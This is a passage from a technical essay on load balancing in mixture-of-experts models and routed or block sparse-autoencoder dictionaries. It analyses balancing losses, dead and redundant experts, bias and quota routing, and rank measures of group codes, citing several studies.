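For a batch of inputs, let $f_g$ be the share that the router sends to expert $g$, and $P_g$ the average probability it gives that expert. The standard load-balancing loss is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = G \sum_{g=1}^{G} f_g P_g$$

The shares $f_g$ change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so the loss trains the router through $P_g$. Under even use, every $f_g$ and $P_g$ is $1/G$ and the loss is 1. If one expert gets every input with probability 1, the loss is $G$. Here are some cases with four experts:

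| Situation | $f$ | $P$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even use | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 1.00 |
| One dead expert, others even | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 1.33 |
| Same, but the dead expert is always second choice | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.23, 0.30 | 0.93 |
| One expert takes all, with certainty | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.00 |
| One expert takes all, by a small margin | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 1.12 |

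In the third row, the winner has probability 0.40 on each input, the dead expert 0.30 and the other two 0.15 each. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a survey by Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), states that the loss reaches its minimum only under even use. That is true if $f$ and $P$ match, but the third row has a lower loss than even use does, even though one expert never gets an input. A loss near 1 therefore does not prove that use is balanced, and one has to count the inputs each expert receives.

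When $f$ and $P$ do match, the loss equals $G/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_g f_g^2$ is an effective number of experts, as Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) point out in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*. (This version gives more weight to the largest loads than the entropy-based $G_{\text{eff}}$.) So one dead expert among many hardly affects the loss. With 64 experts, 63 of them evenly used and one dead, the loss is 1.016.

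### The push on a dead expert

Let $s_j$ be the router's score for expert $j$ on an input $x$, in a batch of $T$ inputs. The softmax has the derivative $\partial p_g/\partial s_j = p_g(\delta_{gj} - p_j)$, where $\delta_{gj}$ is 1 if $g = j$ and 0 otherwise. Treating $f$ as constant gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial s_j} = \frac{G}{T}\,p_j(x)\,\big(f_j - \bar f(x)\big), \qquad \bar f(x) = \sum_g f_g\, p_g(x)$$

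For a dead expert $f_j = 0$, so the gradient is negative and each training step raises the expert's score. But the gradient's magnitude is proportional to $p_j$, the expert's current probability. In the four-expert case with one dead expert, the magnitude is $\frac{4}{3}p_4(1-p_4)/T$, which is 90 times smaller at $p_4 = 0.001$ than at $p_4 = 0.1$. Under plain gradient descent, the time to recover is roughly inversely proportional to the initial value of $p_4$.

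Adam's rescaling weakens this effect. After several thousand steps of consistently small gradients, a neglected expert's router weights can move about as fast as any other expert's. The rescaling stops compensating once the gradients are no larger than the small constant in Adam's divisor, usually $10^{-8}$.

In the Switch SAE, the reconstruction error pushes a neglected expert's score down. Mudide and colleagues minimise the squared error plus $\alpha d L_{\text{bal}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of balancing. Suppose that the selected expert has probability $p$ and that its output $e$ is the part of the input its latents can reproduce. The combined gradient on a dead expert's score is then proportional to

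$$p_j\,\Big(2p(1-p)\|e\|^2 - \alpha d\, G\bar f(x)\Big)$$

The dead expert's own probability multiplies both terms, so it affects how fast the score changes but not the direction. The first term is at most $\|e\|^2/2$. With one dead expert and the others used equally, $G\bar f(x)$ is slightly above 1, so the score always rises if $\alpha$ exceeds $\|e\|^2/(2d)$. For activations whose average squared length is $d$, this threshold is about 0.5.

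The loss can also make the experts' router weights more alike. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, note that the loss updates every expert's router weights in the direction of every input, including inputs that went to other experts. If the inputs share a large mean, all the weights take on some of that mean. They trained two language models of 1 billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with the balancing loss and one with the bias rule described below. In three layers, the average cosine similarity between experts' router weights was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, compared with 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it. The first model also had a penalty on large router scores, which updates all experts in the same way, so balancing may not account for the whole gap. The Switch SAE's router subtracts an offset that starts at the centre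 of the data, which should reduce this problem.

### Training with and without balancing

The comparison in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) shows why balancing became standard. The language model had 256 experts and used 4 for each word. Its training loss penalised the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of both the total router weight and the number of inputs each expert received. These penalties are closely related to the standard loss, which equals 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the loads when $f$ and $P$ match.

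Without balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, so it processed about 28 percent of all words. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 39.8. With either penalty or both, perplexity was 35.6 or 35.7, and the busiest expert had at most 1.47 times the average load. When both penalties were on, multiplying their weights by 100 did not change perplexity.

Without balancing, the coefficient of variation was 3.01, which corresponds to an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of about 25 experts out of 256. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached a perplexity of 39.7, almost the same as the unbalanced model with 256. Most of the harm from imbalance therefore looks like a simple loss of capacity.

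These experts were parts of a language model, and Shazeer and colleagues wanted as much usable capacity as possible. They did not need each expert to have a meaning.

### The Switch SAE

Mudide and colleagues applied the standard load-balancing loss to dictionaries. They trained their routed dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small for 100,000 steps, or about 820 million tokens, with $\alpha = 3$. They used neither resampling nor AuxK.

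In the equal-compute comparison, which counts the operations the design requires, each expert had 24,576 latents, as many as the whole ordinary SAE. Dictionaries with 2, 4 and 8 experts all reconstructed better than ordinary top-k SAEs at the same sparsity, and more experts gave better results. Mudide and colleagues report in a post about the work that these dictionaries needed fewer than 20,000 steps to match the error of a top-k SAE after 100,000. A reader of the post noticed that the released code computed every expert's latents and then discarded most of them, so it did not yet deliver the savings in actual training time.

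**At equal width**, 16 to 128 experts shared the 24,576 latents, and the results were consistently worse than those of the top-k SAE. They were still mostly better than those of an older SAE design with a ReLU and an $\ell_1$ penalty. The gap to the top-k SAE narrowed as the dictionaries grew. Mudide and colleagues also compared dictionaries of equal width with 8 experts and 64 active latents at other places in the network:

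| Activations | Variance explained, top-k | Variance explained, Switch | Loss recovered, top-k | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

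Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A value of 1 means the replacement does no damage, and 0 means it does as much damage as setting the activation to zero. Mudide and colleagues conclude that routing does little harm on the residual stream. The harm is small in absolute terms, but unexplained variance still rises by about 18 percent at layer 8 of GPT-2, compared with 28 percent for the attention output and 22 percent for the MLP output.

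Mudide and colleagues suspect that duplicated latents cause the deficit at equal width. However features are sorted into experts, some that occur together will end up in different experts, so some experts have to learn copies. In support of this, they found that 5 to 10 percent of the dictionary's decoder vectors were near-identical, and the share was lower when more latents were active. They also matched each latent in one expert to its closest latent in another. In a dictionary with 16 experts, the average similarity for every pair of experts was above the value of about 0.2 for random blocks of an ordinary SAE. Some pairs of experts were nearly the same, while one expert had little in common with most of the others.

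There is little evidence on whether balancing helped. Mudide and colleagues tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 100, with both 16 and 32 experts. A value of 3 gave the lowest error in both cases, but the error was not very sensitive to $\alpha$. They did not try $\alpha = 0$. They write in their post that the loss improves reconstruction as well as balance, but they give no figures.

The lower end of this range is close to an ablation, since balancing at 0.001 is 3,000 times weaker than at the default. If most of the 32 experts had died there, the dictionary would have lost most of its latents, and the error should have risen visibly. The low sensitivity suggests that severe collapse did not happen in these runs, even with very weak balancing. Counting the inputs per expert at each value of $\alpha$ would show whether it did.

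### Half the experts inactive despite balancing

A mixture autoencoder shows that a balancing penalty can also fail. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained it on 350,000 small sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. A shared encoder compresses each sketch to 32 numbers, and a router assigns a probability to each of several decoders. During training, all the decoders run, and the model averages their outputs, weighted by these probabilities. After training, only the most probable decoder runs.

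They penalised the squared distance between the average probabilities and an even split, and roughly half of the experts still remained inactive. They suspect the initialisation or the early phase of training. The formulas suggest another possible cause. Written out, their balancing penalty is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \sum_g P_g^2 - \frac{1}{G}$$

When half of the experts are dead and the rest are used evenly, the penalty is only $1/G$, compared with $1 - 1/G$ under full collapse. For 14 experts, these values are 0.07 and 0.93, so most of the penalty is gone once seven experts share the load evenly.

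Nikolic and colleagues also penalised the router's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its probabilities, with twice the weight of the balancing penalty. The entropy penalty lowers the scores of improbable experts. Suppose seven of 14 experts are dead, each with a probability of 0.001, and the router is nearly certain of one of the others. The entropy penalty then pushes a dead expert's score down almost 50 times as hard as the balancing penalty pushes it up. Repeating the experiment without the entropy penalty would show whether it caused the experts to die.

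With about seven active, the surviving experts reached a lower reconstruction loss (15.7) than a version with five experts that routed sketches by their labels (16.6). The best division did not follow the labels exactly, and some cats that looked like faces went to the face expert. But each of the five kinds of sketch made up exactly a fifth of the data, so the experiment does not show how balancing affects rare concepts.

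### When groups stand for concepts

Even load makes sense for the Switch SAE because a single latent represents a concept, and each expert holds hundreds or thousands of latents. If balancing sends half of the Wednesday inputs to a second expert, that expert can learn its own Wednesday latent. The dictionary then contains a duplicate but still represents the concept. Some of the duplicates that Mudide and colleagues found may have arisen this way, which one could check by counting duplicates at different values of $\alpha$.

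The same reasoning fails when each group is supposed to represent one concept. Take four concepts that make up 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent of the inputs, with one group for each:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with its concept | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Share of inputs under even load | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Change | −35 points | −5 points | +17 points | +23 points |
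| Part of its load from other concepts | 0% | 0% | 68% | 92% |

Balancing the load evenly moves 35 percent of all inputs out of the first concept's group. The group for the rarest concept is affected most, because 92 percent of the inputs it then receives are unrelated to that concept. Someone looking at the inputs that activate this group would probably not discover which concept it was meant to represent.

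The standard loss is 1.83 for the correct division and 1.33 for a router that uses three groups evenly and leaves the fourth dead, so by this measure alone the router with the dead group is better.

Reconstruction error works against this, so the outcome depends on $\alpha$. The gradient at the correct division implies that moving one input from the first group to the fourth lowers the penalty by about $\alpha d\,G(f_1 - f_4) = 2.32\,\alpha d$. With $\alpha = 3$, this is nearly $7d$. If activations have an average squared length of $d$, that reduction is nearly seven times the error from not reconstructing the input at all. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the move lowers the total loss only if it raises the error by less than 23 percent of the input's squared length.

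Mixing concepts in one unit raises the loss. Nikolic and colleagues trained a single decoder on all five kinds of sketch and got a loss of 24.0. When they trained it on one kind at a time, with the same number of images, the average loss was 18.4.

Candocia and colleagues tested balancing directly in a model close to a mixture. Their data points fall into six clusters, each with its own linear rule for predicting a number from a point. They fitted 16 experts, more than the data needed, and penalized uneven use of them. They counted a run as a success if the fitted distribution came close enough to the true one.

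- Without the penalty, every run succeeded when the clusters were equally common, and 85 percent did when they were not. The router ended up using about as many experts as the data called for, with an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 6.09 and 3.82 against ideal values of 6 and 3.79.
- At a penalty weight of 0.1, success rates did not change, although $n_{\text{eff}}$ rose to about 7.0 and 5.4.
- At weights of 0.4 and above, only 25 to 45 percent of runs succeeded.

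Strong balancing was harmful even when the clusters were equally common, because it spread six clusters over 16 experts, so unequal frequencies are only part of the problem. A dictionary with more groups than concepts should leave some groups nearly unused, and an even-load penalty prevents this. Candocia and colleagues could also delete surplus experts from the unpenalised models after training without losing accuracy, but the strongly balanced models needed almost all of their experts.

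The best evidence from a real language model is about single latents. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* compares two ways of setting how often each latent fires on GPT-2 activations. One gives every latent the same quota, and the other gives the latent of rank $i$ a quota proportional to $1/(i + 6.8)$, a Zipf curve on which the 100th most common latent fires about 94 times as often as the 10,000th. The unequal quotas recovered over 10 percent more of the language model's loss.

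This is good evidence that equal use worsens reconstruction, though the experiment may overstate how much. The usual procedure in that paper is to train a dictionary without quotas and apply them only in a final phase. If the equal-quota version also started from such a dictionary, its latents had already settled into unequal frequencies, and the quotas then disrupted them. The curve comes from trained SAEs, whose frequencies reflect both how training went and how common the concepts are.

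### A minimum load instead of an even one

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two purposes of balancing, which are to keep experts from collapsing and to give every chip in a cluster the same amount of work. Only the second requires even loads. A dictionary that fits on one chip only needs each group to receive enough load to learn.

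A floor would express this more directly. With a minimum share $m$, the loss could be

$$L_{\text{floor}} = -\lambda \sum_{g:\, f_g < m} P_g$$

The penalty raises the router's probability only for groups below the floor $m$. With $m$ at 1 percent, dividing the inputs into groups of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent incurs no penalty. With $m$ at 5 percent, the rarest concept's group would have to take in another 3 percent of the inputs to avoid the penalty.

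Choosing $m$ is harder in a large block dictionary. With $G = 32{,}768$ and $k = 16$, each group fires once per 2,048 inputs if use is even. A floor at 1 percent of that rate is one firing per 204,800 inputs. A group whose concept occurs 3 times in 10 million inputs would fall below the floor, and to reach it would have to fire on about 15 unrelated inputs for each relevant one. A floor therefore needs an exemption for groups that fire rarely but reconstruct their inputs well.

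The sources contain no test of a minimum usage level for groups. The closest method is the extra loss for rarely used latents in the Feature Choice paper. It applies to latents in the least frequent quarter that also fire less than 60 percent as often as the Zipf curve predicts for their rank. Because the threshold depends on rank, a rare latent does not have to become common. But the loss trains these latents on the reconstruction error and does not directly change how often they fire.

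### Adjusting the choice without a loss

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, balances its experts without a loss term. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give each expert a bias $b_g$ and select the experts with the highest $s_g + b_g$, where $s_g$ is the router's score after a sigmoid. After each batch they update

$$b_g \leftarrow b_g + u\,\text{sign}(\bar c - c_g)$$

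where $c_g$ is the number of inputs expert $g$ received, $\bar c$ is the average over experts, and $u$ is 0.001. The bias affects only the selection. The unbiased score $s_g$ still weights the expert's output, so the rule adds no gradient of its own. As *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains for routing of this kind, the router then learns only through the output weights of the selected experts.

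In a language model with 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 9.50 with the bias rule and 9.56 with a balancing loss. The busiest expert had 1.04 times the average load with the bias rule and 1.72 times with the loss. At 3 billion parameters, the perplexities were 7.92 and 7.97. A step size $u$ of 0.0001 balanced the experts too slowly, and 0.01 made the loads fluctuate late in training.

The advantage for a dead expert is that its bias rises by $u$ per step, no matter how low its probability is. Sigmoid scores lie between 0 and 1, so the bias can close any gap in scores within about 1,000 steps.

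None of the work described here has tried this on a dictionary, and how well it would transfer depends on the design:

- **In the Switch SAE**, the router's probability multiplies the expert's output. An expert that wins through its bias with a probability of 0.001 contributes a thousandth of its output, so the input goes almost entirely unreconstructed. The expert's own gradient is a thousand times too small as well. Designs that activate several experts per input would suffer less, because the other experts still reconstruct the input.
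- **In a block dictionary**, one would rank groups by $\|z_g\|_2 + b_g$. No probability scales the contribution, so a group that gets in this way trains normally. In the earlier example with Gaussian codes, a group at half the normal scale practically never reaches the cut-off length of 4.5. A bias of 2.25 would restore it to a normal firing rate, and at $u = 0.001$ that takes 2,250 steps.
- **In a mixture**, the term $\ln \pi_g$ already acts as a bias, but maximum likelihood lowers it for components that get few inputs. A balancing bias would have to work against that. It would also have to overcome differences in log density that can reach hundreds in thousands of dimensions. A gap of 600 would take 600,000 steps at the same $u$.

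The rule balances more gently, but its target is still even loads, so on the four concepts it would move the same 35 percent of inputs out of the first group. For concept groups, one could combine it with the floor by raising $b_g$ while a group is below the minimum, letting it decay towards zero otherwise, and never making it negative. Common groups would then lose inputs only to groups that are close to dying.

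### Letting groups choose their inputs

In the other approach, expert-choice routing, each expert selects its highest-scoring inputs from a batch, up to a fixed quota. No expert can die, because each one fills its quota in every batch. Mudide and colleagues mention this as future work for the Switch SAE.

Feature Choice SAEs apply the same idea to single latents, with the Zipf-shaped quotas described above. The paper reports no dead latents, even in dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million latents, and better reconstruction than ordinary top-k SAEs at equal sparsity. The absence of dead latents follows from the design and shows only that every latent fires. The improvement in reconstruction is more informative, but part of it may come from the method's ability to use more latents on difficult tokens.

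In a block dictionary, each group would select the inputs on which its code is longest. This would remove norm drift as a cause of dead groups, because a group's codes would compete only with each other. A group with encoder weights at half the normal scale would select the same inputs as it would at full scale.

The method is less suitable for designs with one active expert per input. If each expert picked its inputs independently and the quotas averaged one expert per input, about 37 percent of inputs ($e^{-1}$) would get none. With an average of 16 groups per input, about one input in 9 million would get none.

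Using quotas also requires a way to set them. Equal quotas bring back the problem of the four concepts, and Zipf-shaped ones require deciding which group gets which quota. The Feature Choice paper assigns them by how often each latent already fires. A group that fires rarely only because it trained badly would then keep a small quota.

Finally, whether a group is active on an input depends on the rest of the batch. This is a serious flaw in language models, because later words can influence which experts process earlier ones. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculate that a model with nine such layers, 16 experts and an average of two experts per token could leak 50 bits per token about later text, enough to identify the next token. A dictionary does not predict text, so the leak does not affect its reconstruction error, but it could inflate the loss recovered if the test batch contains whole passages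 and the reconstructions go back into the language model. Replacing each group's quota with a fixed threshold on its code length after training would prevent this and make an input's code independent of the batch.

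## Can a group be active and still be wasted?

Quotas and balancing losses can keep every group firing, but a group can fire often and still be useless in ways that firing counts don't measure. It may duplicate another group, its output may be too small to matter, or its code may vary along only a few of its dimensions.

### Copies in different experts

The clearest evidence of copying comes from routed dictionaries such as the Switch SAE, where Mudide and colleagues found near-identical latents in different experts. Xu and colleagues designed another routed dictionary, the Scale SAE, to avoid this duplication, and they measure redundancy by the same standard, a cosine similarity above 0.9.

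Their first change, activating several experts per input, should reduce copying because the experts can share work. If only one expert is active on the word "apples", it needs latents for both fruit and plural nouns, and the expert that handles "horses" needs its own plural latent. If two experts are active on each word, one plural latent can serve both words.

The second change, feature scaling, acts on the encoder. With $W_i$ as the encoder weights of expert $i$ and $\bar W_i$ as the average of its latents' encoder vectors, the expert uses

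$$\hat W_i = \bar W_i + (1+\omega)(W_i - \bar W_i)$$

The learned parameter $\omega$ always settled at a positive value, which exaggerated the differences between an expert's latents. This scaling does not let the encoder represent anything new, because training could reach the same $\hat W_i$ with $\omega = 0$, so any benefit must come from its effect on training. Under plain gradient descent, the scaling multiplies the learning rate for these differences by $(1+\omega)^2$.

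The abstract reports 24 percent lower reconstruction error and 99 percent less redundancy than earlier routed SAEs. The reduction in error is larger in the GPT-2 experiments, at 37 to 43 percent below the next-best baseline when 32 to 128 latents are active.

These gains depend on the baselines. Xu and colleagues matched all models on compute, so each scores 768 latents per input. The Scale SAE and the Switch SAE have 24,576 latents in total, but the ordinary top-k and gated SAEs have only 768, which is no more than the number of dimensions in the activation. The comparison includes no ordinary SAE with 24,576 latents.

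The Switch SAE also did no better than the 768-latent top-k SAE. This is surprising because Mudide and colleagues found that Switch SAEs beat top-k SAEs at equal compute. The Switch baseline may have trained badly, which would inflate the gains over it. Xu and colleagues do report that the single-expert version of their model trained unstably.

Most of the improvement seems to come from activating more than one expert. Error and redundancy were both high with one active expert and fell sharply with two or more. Having more latents to choose from explains little of this improvement, because going from two active experts to eight also adds latents but hardly reduced the error further.

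Feature scaling helped most when 16 experts but few latents were active, a setting in which error had risen sharply. It reduced error there by 10.9 percent on average. It also cut the share of near-identical latents by more than half when 16 latents were active. If it also halved redundancy in the setting behind the 99 percent figure, activating several experts must already have removed about 98 percent of it.

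Some duplication remained. On the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, two latents from the same expert both represented the company Apple. Another expert had latents for plural nouns, plants and fruits, so it had not specialised in one subject.

A second measure in the paper is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues counted how many active latents each pair of verbs shared, using 13,500 verbs. In models with several active experts, feature scaling lowered this overlap by about 6 percent, which the researchers interpreted as more diversity. Single-expert models already had low overlap, but the researchers interpreted this as redundancy, because similar verbs were activating different copies of the same latent. Low overlap can therefore indicate either diversity or redundancy, and telling them apart requires checking for copies.

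Copying looks rarer in block dictionaries. Dalili and Mahdavi examined the 500 most active groups of a SASA dictionary trained on GPT-2, with $b = 6$ and about 2,000 groups. For each pair of groups, they took the largest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The median was 0.131. Two random subspaces of four to six dimensions would score roughly 0.11 to 0.15, so a typical pair is no closer than chance. Only 0.16 percent of pairs, about 200, scored above 0.5, and even these may not be copies, because a pair can score high by sharing a single direction. The test leaves out the less active groups, which would probably include any revived group that had copied a healthy one.

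### Normal load, almost no output

An expert can receive its full share of inputs and contribute almost nothing. The evidence is from language models, not dictionaries. In training notes on models with 60 and 180 billion parameters, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe experts that shrank without affecting any of the usual measurements. Each layer of the smaller model had 768 experts, with 8 active per token, plus a shared expert that processed every token. DeepSeek's bias rule balanced the load.

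In the lower layers, the experts' weight norms grew at first and then declined, eventually to less than a tenth of their initial values. Training and validation loss kept falling normally, and the load looked healthy. When Jin and colleagues masked every expert in an affected layer except the shared one, the model performed almost as well as before.

These experts multiply the outputs of two weight matrices and pass the product through a third. If the weights in all three shrink to a tenth of their original size, the output shrinks to roughly a thousandth, so masking unsurprisingly made very little difference.

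Jin and colleagues trace the shrinkage to the optimiser, AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam by also shrinking every weight in proportion to its size at each step. The gradients in the lower layers were so small that the constant in Adam's divisor, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, reduced the updates. If a weight's gradient is steady at $10^{-9}$, the constant makes Adam's update 11 times smaller but does not weaken the decay.

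Lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ and switching to the Muon optimiser each kept the weight norms in the normal range, but downstream performance did not improve accordingly. A normal weight norm therefore does not prove that an expert is useful.

A temporary extra loss worked better. It trained the first layer with experts to predict the next token on its own, so that later layers could not compensate for it. Jin and colleagues applied it for the first 4,000 of 135,000 training steps of the 180-billion-parameter model. It prevented the collapse and raised scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, by 2.8 and 4.8 points.

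This exact failure is unlikely in a dictionary because it has no later layers to compensate. But block dictionaries can fail in a similar way if norm drift leaves a group with a large-norm code and a tiny decoder. Such a group takes one of the $k$ places and adds almost nothing to the reconstruction.

### Measuring output instead of input

The standard measure of load imbalance, MaxVio, is the largest load divided by the mean load, minus 1, where an expert's load is the number of tokens it receives. Li, Jin and colleagues propose MaxVio-mass, which instead defines load as the sum of the weights by which the model multiplies the expert's outputs.

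Suppose experts A and B process half of the inputs together, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and experts C and D process the other half with the same weights. Every expert receives the same number of inputs, so MaxVio is 0. But A and C each receive 45 percent of the total weight, so MaxVio-mass is 0.8.

Li and colleagues also found redundancy that no measure of load can detect. In the early layers of a model with 512 experts, the router gave its first- and eighth-ranked experts nearly equal scores, so the chosen experts were almost interchangeable with those just below the cut-off.

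MaxVio-mass also has a limitation, since it counts the weights but not the size of the outputs they multiply. An expert with weight 0.9 and an output of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.1 from a partner with weight 0.1 and an output of length 1. The measure for a dictionary should therefore be based on the contribution itself, which is $c_g = z_g D_g$ in a block dictionary and the expert's output times its router probability in a routed one.

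The average length of $c_g$ over the inputs that activate the group is a good first measure of the group's usefulness. *REAP the Experts* (2025), which deletes experts from language models, uses the same score and averages only over active inputs so that a rare specialist does not look useless. But in *UMoE* (2026), which prunes language models for a particular domain, keeping the most frequently used experts worked about as well as using this score.

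A long contribution may still be unhelpful, so the increase in error when a group is removed is more informative. With $r$ as the reconstruction error, removing group $g$ changes the squared error on one input by

$$\Delta_g = \|r + c_g\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = \|c_g\|^2 + 2\,r \cdot c_g$$

This takes no extra pass through the dictionary. A negative value means the group is making the reconstruction of that input worse.

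*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) applies a similar test to language models by zeroing one expert and recording the rise in loss. The rise was smaller in models with more experts. Redundancy may be one reason, but an expert among 128 also handles fewer tokens than one among 16. Averaging $\Delta_g$ over only the inputs that activate the group removes the effect of this difference in token count.

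Removing groups one at a time can miss overlap. If two groups each supply half of a vector $v$ and nothing else is missing, removing either costs $\|v\|^2/4$, but removing both costs $\|v\|^2$. In general,

$$\Delta_{gh} = \Delta_g + \Delta_h + 2\,c_g \cdot c_h$$

so the last term measures how much the two contributions reinforce or cancel each other. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) records products of this kind for experts that are active on the same token and uses them to decide which experts to delete.

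Copies in a Switch SAE are never active together, so this term is always zero for them. They can be found by excluding one expert, rerouting the input, and measuring the error. If the replacement expert reconstructs the input about as well, the excluded expert was redundant on that input.

### Stable rank and effective rank

A group can make a large contribution and still leave some of its $b$ dimensions idle. Two measures estimate how many it uses, and they can give very different answers. Take a group with $b = 4$ whose code has 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of its variance along its four principal axes. Let $Z$ be the matrix of its codes on active inputs, with the mean removed, and $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ the variances along those axes. The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest:

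$$\text{srank}(Z) = \frac{\|Z\|_F^2}{\|Z\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j}{\lambda_1} = \frac{100}{60} \approx 1.67$$

Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sampling from large matrices*, call the stable rank the numerical rank. The effective rank, which dimension utilisation is based on, is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, and here it is 2.97. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in *The Effective Rank* as a real-valued extension of the ordinary rank. Both measures equal 1 when the code varies along one axis and 4 when it varies equally along all four. Otherwise, the stable rank depends on the largest axis's share of the variance, while the effective rank also reflects how the rest is spread.

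The gap can be much wider in a group with $b = 16$:

| Variance along the 16 axes | Stable rank | Effective rank | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal axes, the others empty | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.19 |
| One axis with a third, the others sharing the rest equally | 3.0 | 11.5 | 0.72 |
| All equal | 16.0 | 16.0 | 1.00 |

Fel and colleagues measured both on the final layer of the vision model DINOv3. The mean stable rank levelled off between 2 and 4, even when groups had 16 dimensions. They conclude from this that DINOv3's concepts are about three-dimensional on average.

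At $b = 16$, the Grassmannian and free-encoder versions had a utilisation of about 0.6 to 0.66, which is an effective rank of about ten. The Group Lasso version had a utilisation of 0.17, which is an effective rank of 2.7. The first two designs therefore resemble the second row of the table more than the first, with many small axes that together carry much of the variance. The Group Lasso version looks as if most of its dimensions have collapsed, but it is the only one of the three whose effective rank matches a three-dimensional concept.

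All three designs trained on the same activations, so the difference must come from the designs. Either the Group Lasso version loses real dimensions, or the other two fill spare dimensions with variance that is not part of the concept.

### Penalties that reduce rank

The Group Lasso penalty depends only on the length of the code, but it can still reduce rank because the decoder's norm is limited. Without that limit, the decoder could grow and the codes could shrink without changing the reconstruction. Suppose the limit is $\|D_g\|_F \leq 1$, as in the free-encoder version. A group that uses one direction can give it length 1, so a contribution of length $L$ needs a code of length $L$. A group that uses $m$ directions equally can give each a length of only $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the same contribution needs a code of length $\sqrt{m}\,L$. With 16 directions, the penalty is four times as high. The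 free-encoder version doesn't penalise code length, which is consistent with its higher utilisation.

Dalili and Mahdavi reduce rank on purpose. SASA's loss includes

$$\lambda_{dim} \sum_g \|W_g D_g\|_*$$

where $W_g D_g$ is the linear map from the input to the group's contribution and the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of its singular values. A map with one singular value of 3 costs 3. A map with three singular values of 1.73 has the same sum of squares but costs 5.2, so concentrating on few directions is cheaper.

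We can work out which directions the penalty removes in a simple case, where the group's axes are perpendicular and no other group covers them. Let $f_g$ be the group's firing rate and $v_j$ the mean squared activation along axis $j$ when the group is active. The best singular value $s_j$ minimises $f_g v_j (1-s_j)^2 + \lambda_{dim}\, s_j$, which gives

$$s_j = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda_{dim}}{2 f_g v_j}\Big)$$

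The penalty removes axes with small $v_j$, as intended. But $f_g$ appears in the same place, so a group that fires a tenth as often loses axes with up to ten times as much activation. Two concepts with the same shape can end up with different ranks just because one is rarer. For a silent group, $f_g$ is zero and the penalty shrinks its whole map towards zero, which makes the group harder to revive. SASA's auxiliary loss, which trains inactive coordinates on the reconstruction error, works against this shrinkage. Multiplying each group's penalty by $f_g$ would remove both effects, whereas dividing it by the amount of data the group receives would be wrong for silent groups.

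Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic data with 128 features of one to eight dimensions, using 128 groups with $b = 10$. They counted the singular values needed to reach 90 percent of the map's sum of squares:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Groups for one-dimensional features | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Groups for eight-dimensional features | 8.1 | 7.9 |

The penalty mostly reduced rank where there was more than needed, and it lowered explained variance slightly. But it still overestimated the size of the smallest features, giving 4.2 instead of the true value of 1.

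The first column suggests that some of the ten effective dimensions in the wider DINOv3 groups could be filler. Without a penalty, a group whose feature needed one dimension used about seven of its ten. This count describes the map and not the codes, so it is not directly comparable with utilisation.

### A small concept or lost dimensions?

Low rank is the right result for a small concept. In DINOv3, the stable rank levelled off even though the designs without a rank penalty had room for more large axes, which supports the view that the low rank there reflects small concepts. However, the Group Lasso version left more of the activation unexplained. It may have lost real dimensions, but its threshold also shortens every code it keeps, which raises the error whatever the rank.

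A group's small axes can reflect real structure. Fel and colleagues show this for a group with $b = 16$ trained on InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves. They rotated a curve through 360 degrees and split the group's response into parts that repeat once, twice and three times per turn, which accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. When they replaced everything in the input except the once-per-turn part with noise of equal strength, the other two parts dropped to 0.04 percent each, so the originals were not noise. Each part spans two dimensions. If its variance is split evenly between them, the stable rank is only 3.4, although the structure spans six dimensions.

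That check works because the experimenter can rotate the curve. For most groups nobody knows in advance what to vary, but a comparison between inputs that activate the group and inputs that don't could serve instead:

1. Collect the inputs that activate the group and split them into two halves. On each input compute $r + c_g$, the part of the activation that the other groups leave to this one.
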